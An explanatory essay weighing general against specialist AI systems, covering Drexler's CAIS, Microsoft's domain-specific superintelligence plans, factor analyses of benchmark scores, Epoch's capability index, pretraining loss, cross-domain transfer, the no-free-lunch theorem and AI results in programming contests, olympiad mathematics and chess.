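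A service can perform a narrow task while drawing on broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, which could benefit from a deep understanding of psychology, history and chemistry. A translation system could know more about all of these than any person and still only translate. Goldfeder and colleagues want to concentrate a system's capacity on a few tasks, but Drexler mainly wants to limit what each system is for.

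CAIS is therefore a way of organising general superhuman ability, not an alternative to it. In a talk published by Effective Altruism, Drexler said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". He argued that a single agent with its own long-term goals would be riskier than the services and provide nothing they couldn't. Developers can test a fixed service before releasing it and use other services to check it for mistakes.

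The main reply is that integrated agents would outcompete a collection of services, because an agent can keep the whole job in memory and act without waiting for instructions. If AI services did 95% of a project 100 times faster than people, and people did the remaining 5%, the coordination, at normal speed, the project would finish about 17 times faster. An agent that did everything 100 times faster would take about a sixth as long as the services and their human coordinators.

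Drexler can answer that AI services can also do some of the coordination, so people need not do it all themselves. He also sees human guidance as part of delivering what clients want, and expects competition to create little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. This is plausible for designing an aircraft, where the client has many preferences, but less so for an investor who only wants more money and would happily give a system one open-ended instruction. If the coordinating service accepted that instruction, the collection of services would behave much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

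The reply suggests that bounded services won't stay bounded unless clients or governments insist on it, though it doesn't show that such services are infeasible. Drexler himself warns that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build. He also expected different services to be largely separate systems, but one language model can now translate, summarise and write code. Developers can still give such a model a narrow job, so the idea of bounded roles has held up better than the idea of separate systems.

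### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft adopted a version of this view in November 2025, when it set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) notes that the company had previously agreed not to pursue AGI as part of its partnership with OpenAI. Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes the team's goal as AI that serves people, stays within limits and tends "towards the domain specific". He contrasts this with a system "designed to beat all humans at all tasks".

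Suleyman's argument is mainly about control. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system that keeps getting smarter than they are, which they would have to do "constantly, in perpetuity". He expects a series of domain-specific superintelligences with restricted autonomy to be easier to contain. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposal for "tool AI" has a similar aim. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft was willing to give up some capability for the sake of control, and quotes Suleyman as saying that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

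Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialists, as Suleyman does, but the ideal system they want to build can learn to do anything. This ability is close to the open-ended "learning to learn" that Suleyman associates with the unbounded kind of superintelligence and regards as a large part of the danger.

His best example of a specialist is MAI-DxO, a medical system that solved 85% of the difficult diagnostic cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. He says human doctors reach at most about 20% and order many more expensive tests. He doesn't specify what the doctors could consult, so the comparison is hard to interpret. Another of his examples, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, plan and feel supported, isn't specific to any domain.

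Microsoft's models have since become broader. In June 2026, the company announced seven models of its own for images, speech, transcription, coding and reasoning. The reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97% on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, which *Microsoft Build 2026* (Microsoft AI, 2026) cites as evidence of "general-purpose reasoning abilities". In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) still calls humanist superintelligence the ultimate goal and says that AI must remain a tool under human control, but no longer says that it should be domain-specific.

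Specialisation now appears mostly in how customers use the models. Microsoft lets companies use reinforcement learning to train its models further on records of their own work. It reports that a version tuned for Excel performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and that one tuned for the consulting firm McKinsey beat GPT-5.5 at a tenth of the cost, though the saving is partly a projection from published prices. Microsoft is also building a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic and expects it to reach a level that "today's general-purpose systems simply cannot match".

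If these results hold up, they are good evidence that a company with a well-defined job can benefit from a specialist. But Microsoft makes its tuned specialists by adapting models that already have broader abilities, so it still has to build those broader models first.

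## Do a model's abilities rise together?

Developers of specialists and of general systems both start from broadly trained models, so how those models improve matters to both. If one underlying ability accounts for most of a model's results, improving that ability will raise its performance in every domain, and continued improvement would naturally lead to a generally superhuman model. If its abilities are mostly separate, developers will have to reach superhuman performance one domain at a time. In the earlier example, where the domains were independent, the chance of matching the best humans in all 20 was 36%. It would be 95% if the domains always succeeded or failed together.

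Current models' abilities seem to rise together only to some extent. A model that does better on one benchmark usually does better on others, but this is partly because a bigger training budget improves all abilities at once. Training after pretraining can also raise some abilities much more than others.

### How factor analysis finds a common ability

Psychologists developed factor analysis because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To apply it to AI, a researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, rescales every column to the same average and spread, and works out how strongly each pair of columns correlates. The simplest explanation for a table full of positive correlations is a single common factor:

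*xᵢⱼ* = *λⱼgᵢ* + *eᵢⱼ*.

Here *xᵢⱼ* is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, and *gᵢ* is the model's level of the common factor. The loading *λⱼ* measures how much the benchmark depends on that factor, and *eᵢⱼ* is the part of the score the factor doesn't explain. If the equation is right, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the whole table of correlations. The square of a loading is the share of that benchmark's variance (the spread of scores between models) that the factor explains.

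A related method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of columns that captures as much of the variance as possible. If *k* benchmarks all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component captures

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*

of the variance. With ten benchmarks, that is 82% for a correlation of 0.8, 37% for a correlation of 0.3 and 10% for no correlation at all.

Even a very strong common factor does not show how models compare with people. If scores in mathematics and nursing were perfectly correlated across models, every model could still be better at mathematics than the best mathematicians and worse at nursing than a newly qualified nurse. The factor would only imply that the next model will be better at both.

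### What the studies found

The best-known studies are from 2023 and 2024, and they mostly cover models built before developers used reinforcement learning on a large scale. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) applied factor analysis to 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variance. This figure probably overstates how closely abilities rise together, because many entries on the larger leaderboard were modified copies of the same few base models, and near-copies tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses.

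Ilić and Gignac (2024) followed this up with 591 models and 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. They again found a strong general factor, along with a smaller one for knowledge and reading. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or just how much the models had learned.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded instead that ability was "not monolithic" and was better explained by three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) applied principal component analysis to about 80 base models. The first component captured roughly 80% of the variance, and the first three together captured about 97%.

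All four studies found that scores mostly rise together. Their results conflict less than they appear to, because a first component that explains 80% of the variance leaves room for weaker factors, and whether a researcher reports one ability or three depends partly on which tests are included. None of the studies included physical work or long projects with no answer key.

### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

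For current models, the most useful single number is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to put people who sat different tests on one scale. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If *α* is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit above it scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A computer adjusts all the values of *C*, *D* and *α* until the predictions come as close as possible to the real scores.

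According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method can estimate a model's capability from any subset of the benchmarks, so it can compare models that were never run on the same one. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have no useful benchmark in common, but a chain of intermediate models and benchmarks connects them.

The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen linearly since then, by 14 points a year. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. The record rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the frontier as a whole, the pace of progress rose by 90% in April 2024.

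The index is too imprecise to rank the leaders. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the scores of GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

The index also can't establish that a common ability exists, because its formula assumes one. It would give every model a single *C* even if ability in mathematics were unrelated to ability in law. The evidence for a common ability has to come from how well *C* predicts the individual scores, and from whether the prediction errors have a pattern.

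Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. The first component was general capability. The second distinguished models that are good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, hence the name. So some of the variation that general capability doesn't explain follows a consistent pattern, which probably reflects what a company chose to train for. If developers can deliberately change a model's score on the second component, its abilities are at least partly separable.

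Trends over time show something similar. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it checked. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no access to external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of setting. That could explain why an acceleration that looked general on the other measures did not extend to a slightly unusual coding test.

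### Three objections to the common factor

The first problem is that the correlations may reflect only the models' size and budget. Across a primary school, children with bigger feet read better, because foot size and reading ability both increase with age. Similarly, a large, recent and expensive model will beat a small, old and cheap one at nearly everything, even if no ability helps any other. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between a model's size and its score on the general factor.

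A researcher can estimate how much of a correlation is left among models with equal budgets. If *r* is the correlation between two benchmarks, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with training compute, the remaining correlation is

(*r* − *ab*)/√((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If models' scores in mathematics and law correlate at 0.85 and each correlates with compute at 0.9, the correlation between them after controlling for compute is (0.85 − 0.81)/0.19, or about 0.21. What looked like a single general ability would then mostly reflect differences in compute.

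Whether abilities are really connected matters most if developers put most of their effort into mathematics and coding, because gains there will spread to other fields only if there is a connection. If developers instead keep spending more on everything, their models will keep improving at everything, whether or not the abilities are connected.

A second objection is that the people who build models also largely decide which benchmarks exist and which get reported. These benchmarks favour abilities that are easy to grade, and developers train models for the same kinds of task. An ability that no benchmark measures can't weaken the common factor, however poorly it correlates with the rest. The studies therefore support a common factor in easily graded computer work, but not across everything people do.

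The third objection concerns units. On its original scale, Epoch AI put the average improvement at the frontier at about 0.6 units a year, which it described as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the current scale the same gap is 12.4 points. This change of scale is harmless, like changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The choice of the curve σ is more serious, because it makes a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark count as much as a rise from 88% to 95%, and no experiment has shown that these are equal gains in ability.

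The equation can even be rewritten without changing a single prediction. If *C*′ = *e*^*C* and *D*′ = *e*^*D*, then

σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)) = *C*′^*α*/(*C*′^*α* + *D*′^*α*).

Both versions fit the data equally well, but a series of models that improves linearly on the *C* scale improves exponentially on the *C*′ scale. The index can therefore show that one model is better than another, and that progress has sped up in the index's units, but not whether intelligence itself is growing linearly or exponentially.

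Other measures have the same weakness. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a software task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but above that, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

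### Pretraining loss as a rival measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers pretraining loss to benchmarks as a measure of a model's abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "*harnessing*" intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, pretraining loss should be closer to the source of a model's abilities than any collection of tests.

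OpenAI measures its models' loss on its internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68–0.70.

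Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models that OpenAI listed. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, but takes about one year at the new rate.

Loss and the capability indexes did not speed up together, as they should have if they measured the same thing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, Epoch's index rose from 126 to 153. Then in 2026 the loss began to fall quickly, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*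 (2026) reports that METR found no matching change in Epoch's index or its own. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, and that this can raise benchmark scores when the loss barely moves.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the clearest examples of the mismatch. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The table combines Kaplan's figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them, with Epoch's scores. Anthropic's index is its internal version of Epoch's.

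| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 |

(Epoch lists Claude 3.6 Sonnet as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The OpenAI and Anthropic losses aren't comparable, because each company measures them on its own code.)

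GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores about 20 points higher on both indexes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5's loss is about 0.026 lower than o3's, a difference equal to more than a year of progress at the pace of the time, yet it scores 9 to 12 points lower on the indexes.

This is strong evidence that loss leaves out a large part of what makes a model capable, but it isn't evidence against a common ability. The indexes are also single numbers, so they can't be used to tell whether o3 beats GPT-4.5 in all subjects or mainly in those where reinforcement learning is easiest, such as mathematics and coding. That would require comparing the two models' capability profiles.

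Loss still predicts a good deal about a model's scores. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple equation using the base model's loss and the release date explained 90% of the variance in their scores on Epoch's index. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. So roughly half of the progress among open models came with better prediction, and the rest came from something else. The sample is small, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models.

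The shape of OpenAI's curve may also be partly an artefact. The company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the published figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord has also questioned the curve's shape and suggested that recent models may look better because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov's data partly ease the concern about code, since losses on code, web text and other material rose and fell together.

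### Does training in mathematics or coding help elsewhere?

Correlations between abilities can't show what would happen if a developer improved just one of them. Finding out requires training a model in one domain and testing it in others. These tests matter most for reinforcement learning because it has driven much of the recent progress.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other domains. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, some by reinforcement learning and others by imitating worked solutions. The copies trained by reinforcement learning improved in other domains too, while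 those trained by imitation often lost general abilities.

This suggests that the training method matters at least as much as the subject. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts what a model already does, whereas imitation trains it to write more like someone else. In the study, imitation changed the model's internal workings and output much more than reinforcement learning did.

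How well training in one domain carries over to another also depends on the subject. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains. Training in other domains easily improved performance in mathematics, coding and science, but logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mostly needed training of their own. The researchers attribute this to pretraining, which includes much more mathematics, code and science than material from the other three domains.

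If they are right, reinforcement learning in one domain mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has in other domains. Pretraining would then supply most of the common ability, as Pachocki thinks, and reinforcement learning would make more of it usable. In fields that pretraining hardly covers, the model would have little knowledge for reinforcement learning to make usable.

Neither experiment comes close to settling the question for the strongest models. Both used much smaller models and far less reinforcement learning than the leading companies do, and both tested transfer between tasks with checkable answers. Answering science questions is much more similar to mathematics than negotiation or nursing is, so practising mathematics may improve the first without improving the others. Training on one task can also make a model worse at another.

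The records of individual companies are suggestive but hard to interpret. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that the 2024 acceleration in Epoch's index came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, relays a different explanation from METR, that AI systems now do much of Anthropic's research and are probably the main reason its faster pace has continued. METR's reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. If nostalgebraist is right, one training method raised the average across many benchmarks, but most of those benchmarks were of the kind that suits the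 method.

### What would settle the question

The most informative experiment would be a larger version of the one by Huan and colleagues. A leading developer would take one base model and give it a large amount of reinforcement learning in mathematics and coding only. People outside the company would choose the other domains in advance, including ones with no automatic grader, such as teaching, negotiation and directing physical work. Separate copies of the same base model would get an equal amount of training in each of those domains. For each domain, the result would be a transfer ratio:

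*T* = (gain from training in mathematics and coding) / (gain from training in the domain itself).

If training in mathematics and coding raised a model's negotiation score by 2 points and direct training in negotiation raised it by 10, *T* would be 0.2. With ratios near 1 in nearly every domain, developers could improve one general ability and expect the others to improve too, whereas with ratios near 0 they would have to train for each domain separately. The experiment would have to continue past the level of the best humans, since abilities that rise together up to that level might not do so beyond it.

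A cheaper test, which needs no new training, would have forecasters predict a new model's score on an unfamiliar benchmark from its position on Epoch's index alone. If the predictions were consistently about as accurate as a repeat run of the benchmark, even on benchmarks that model developers had no part in choosing, that would be strong evidence that current models have a common ability. If the errors were large, and models beat the predictions mainly in areas where their developers had concentrated training, that would suggest separate abilities. The test couldn't rule out that some models do better across benchmarks just because more was spent on training them, so it would work best on models that cost about the same to train.

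## Can one general model beat the best specialists?

Even if a general model's abilities rise together, a specialist could still beat it at each task by training only on that task. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to do better, partly because of a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem is a weak argument for specialists, and results from actual contests are mixed. General models have overtaken systems built for programming contests and olympiad mathematics, but in April 2026 they were still far behind specialized systems at chess.

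### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the theorem in 1997. It concerns search algorithms, which look for a good solution by trying one candidate after another. Averaged over every possible problem, all search algorithms do equally well. Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning a year earlier. If every function from inputs to labels is equally likely, then for any two learning algorithms *A* and *B*,

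𝔼(Φ | *m*, *A*) = 𝔼(Φ | *m*, *B*),

where Φ is the error on inputs the algorithm hasn't seen and *m* is the number of examples it has learned from.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, and each has the label 0 or 1, which allows eight possible functions. The learner sees that *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, and has to guess *c*. Only two of the eight functions fit those labels, one in which *c* is 0 and one in which it is 1. Whether the learner tosses a coin or uses the most sophisticated statistics available, its guess is right half the time on average across those two functions. Adding more inputs doesn't help, because for every function that fits the data and labels an unseen input 0, there is another that differs only in labelling it 1.

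Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that an algorithm's success depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. For example, scientists often choose between learning methods by testing them on held-out data and keeping the one that does best. Averaged over all possible functions, keeping the worst method would work just as well. Wolpert doesn't recommend doing this, and he doesn't think all functions are equally likely.

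The theorem therefore doesn't favour specialists. If every function were equally likely, AlphaFold's learning method would do no better than guessing either. A specialist does well if its assumptions fit its domain, and a general learner can do well if many domains fit the same assumptions.

### Why one learner can work in many domains

*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, discusses the exact condition under which all search algorithms perform equally well on average. Every problem in the set must be equally likely, and shuffling a problem's values among its inputs must always produce another problem in the set. For example, shuffling today's temperatures among the towns on a map produces a map where neighbouring towns' temperatures are unrelated, and the theorem requires such maps to be as likely as real ones. Igel and Toussaint conclude that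 problems of practical interest are unlikely to meet this condition.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues make a similar argument in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), using the length of the shortest program that produces a set of data. Almost all random data are incompressible. Fewer than 1 in 500,000 random bit strings have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Real data can be compressed because they contain patterns that a short program can describe. Neural networks also favour simple patterns, even before training, which could explain why the same kind of network works on images, speech and text.

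Goldblum and colleagues tested whether a network designed for photographs could make predictions from tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts. They turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column and trained the network on these images. Its built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels were useless here, but it still made good predictions on new rows. In another test, they combined a small network that does better on small data sets with a large one that does better on big data sets, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination did well on both small and big data sets.

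Wolpert objected to earlier arguments of this kind because showing that real problems aren't uniformly distributed doesn't establish which algorithm to use, and a preference for simple patterns is itself an assumption about the world. He is right, but this isn't much of a problem for general models. Goldblum and colleagues make the assumption openly and offer evidence that it holds across many kinds of real data, but their experiments don't show that a general learner will be the best one in any particular domain. A network designed for photographs may predict airline delays well and still do worse than a method designed for tables.

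### What a limited budget changes

Part of the case for specialists survives without the theorem. Computing power, data and parameters are limited, and a general model has to spread them over many tasks. Suppose a specialist spends a budget *B* on one task. A general model spends a budget *G* evenly on *n* tasks, and each dollar spent on another task helps this one as much as *s* dollars spent on it directly. The general model's effective budget for each task is

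*E* = *G*/*n* + *sG*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

With ten tasks and *s* = 0.5, this comes to 0.55*G*. The general model then matches all ten specialists once *G* is about 1.8*B*, whereas building the ten specialists would take 10*B*. If *s* is zero, both approaches need the same total budget, and if *s* is negative, the specialists need less. But a specialist with the same budget as the general model does better at its own task whenever *s* is below 1.

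Specialist models should win when budgets are equal, but they usually aren't. A company can spend far more on a model it will sell to everyone than on one for structural biologists. A specialist model can also run out of useful data in its own domain, and then training it on data from other domains may be the best way left to improve it.

A negative *s* corresponds to negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a model worse at another. This can happen because tasks compete for the same parameters, or because they pull a parameter in opposite directions. For example, suppose a model has one parameter *w*, and its error is (*w* − 1)² on the first task and (*w* + 1)² on the second. A specialist makes no error on its own task, with *w* = 1 for the first and *w* = −1 for the second. A model trained equally on both tasks ends up at *w* = 0, with an error of 1 on each.

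The conflict disappears if the model has two parameters and can tell which task it is facing. Many large language models use a more elaborate version of this idea, called a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many small networks, the experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and passes the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is

*y* = Σ *gᵢ*(*x*) *Eᵢ*(*x*),

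where *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *gᵢ*(*x*) is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for most experts. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, use two Nvidia models of this type. The smaller, Nemotron-3-Nano, has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. The larger, Nemotron-3-Ultra, has 550 billion and uses 55 billion.

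Goldfeder and colleagues regard developers' use of routing as an admission that a uniformly general model doesn't work. But routing also greatly reduces the computation needed to run a large model, so developers would want it even if tasks never interfered with each other. They also don't normally assign subjects to the model's experts. The router and the experts learn together, and there is no guarantee that any expert will correspond to a subject such as chemistry or law.

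A mixture of experts is one model by the strict standard of having a single set of trained parameters. Its experts share the model's other layers, so training on law can improve or worsen how the model handles chemistry. When a dispatcher chooses between separately trained systems, improving the chess engine has no effect on the protein model.

### Programming contests

In 2024, OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a specially prepared version of its general reasoning model o1, in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI prepared it. OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems, and its engineers designed a strategy for the contest. The system divided each problem into its scored parts and wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part. It then grouped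 the programs that behaved identically on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted programs from the best ones, within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 out of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile.

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer general model, this time without an elaborate strategy. The model wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. They scored 395.64 points, well above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o1-ioi had needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach that threshold. o3 had also learned a version of one of the engineers' tricks during training. It often wrote a slow but simple program to check the answers of its faster one.

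On the contest website Codeforces, specialisation raised the rating of OpenAI's o1 from 1673 to 2214. An early version of o3, the next general model, reached 2724 without specialisation. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, so this result mainly shows a newer model beating an older one. Specialising o1 added 541 points, about half the 1,051 points gained by moving to o3, which came within months.

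General models kept improving. At the IOI in 2025, a group of OpenAI's general reasoning models finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*, the best model in the group was the same one that had just won gold in mathematics. At the 2025 world programming finals for university teams, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to OpenAI's account, quoted by Simon Willison (2025). OpenAI says it trained no model specifically for that contest.

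In 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest for the world's best competitive programmers. It scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small amount of software for running it at scale.

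Specialists also had a success in 2026, when a version of Nemotron-3-Ultra outscored the best human contestant at the IOI by 535.4 to 498.27, out of a possible 600. Ficek and colleagues entered it unofficially, under the same time limits and internet ban as the human contestants. They believe it was the first AI system to beat the top contestant on any IOI problem set.

However, their measurements suggest that specialised training contributed only a small part of this result. On the 2025 problems, the unmodified Ultra model scored about 273 points with single attempts. Training it on 477,642 worked solutions raised the score to 304. The score then rose to 502 when the model worked in five rounds, each time writing hundreds of programs, submitting ten and learning from the scores. A general model can use the same search procedure. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time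 Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had already reached the 2025 gold threshold by applying extensive search to gpt-oss-120b, an open general model.

For the 2026 contest, the specialist learned from worked solutions generated by GLM-5.2, another general model. With single attempts at the 2025 problems, GLM-5.2 scored 66.0% and the specialist scored 59.4%. GLM-5.2 might have done even better in 2026 with the same search and the same peak of 760 graphics processors as the specialist.

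Specialisation helped weaker models more. Nemotron-3-Nano rose from 21.7% to 48.5% on the 2025 problems, overtaking the unmodified Ultra model, which is 18 times its size. This is a good reason to build specialists if the aim is a small, cheap model, but it is less relevant to which system will be best.

### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has followed a similar course. Scores from different years aren't strictly comparable, because the problems change.

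| Year | System | Type | Score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | specialists | 28 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | general, with extra mathematical training | 35 |
| 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron system | specialist based on a general model | 30 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | general | 42 (unofficial) |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | general | 41 (unofficial) |

Google DeepMind's 2024 specialist systems worked in formal languages, so experts had to translate the problems for them, and the systems needed two to three days of computation. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a year later a version of Gemini read the problems in ordinary English and wrote its proofs within the 4.5-hour limit.

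That version was partly specialized. Google DeepMind had trained it further on mathematical problems and proofs, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some hints about IMO problems. OpenAI's result from the same year is better evidence for general models. Its experimental model also solved five of the six problems, with no tools, and Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying the approach was not a "narrow, task-specific methodology".

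Nvidia's specialist model officially took part in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* gives its score as 30, one point above the gold cutoff, after about 4,800 hours of graphics-processor time. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a post by the coding-software company Cline, reports the best scores of several general models on the same problems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem for $3.23, and DeepSeek V4 Flash matched Nvidia's 30 points for 12 cents. The comparison is loose, because olympiad graders marked only Nvidia's proofs and Cline chose each model's best score. But the difference in cost is probably too large for these flaws to explain.

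The olympiad is now too easy to separate the strongest systems. Models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores in the official grading, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) also reports that an investor tried the problems on four other models, and all four got the full 42 points. Three came from general AI companies and one from Axiom Math, which specialises in mathematics. Any remaining advantage for general or specialist models would have to show up on harder work, such as open problems.

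### Chess

Chess is the clearest case in which specialists have stayed ahead. The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which predicts that a player rated *D* points below an opponent will score

1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400))

of the available points. That is about 9% for a gap of 400 points and 1% for a gap of 800.

| System | Rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 3652 | computer chess list, April 2026 |
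| Leela Chess Zero | 3444 | computer chess list, April 2026 |
| DeepMind's chess transformer | 2895 | Lichess, fast games |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1869 | AI Chess Leaderboard, April 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | Game Arena's internal scale |
| o3, at low reasoning effort | about 758 | games against the engine Dragon 1 |

The first three ratings come from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), and the others come from Doroshenko (*AI Benchmark Digest*, 2026), *Game Arena* (2026) and *LLM CHESS* (2025). The ratings use different scales, so subtracting one from another doesn't give an exact gap. Still, the best human players are rated a little above 2800, so the language models in the table were well below both the engines and the best people. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *ChessArena* that none of 13 language models could beat an engine that plays like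 a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. Stronger models have come out since April 2026 and may have narrowed the gap.

An early version of o3 outperformed 99.8% of competitors on Codeforces, but it played chess only slightly better than an average player. Skill at contest programming evidently doesn't transfer much to chess.

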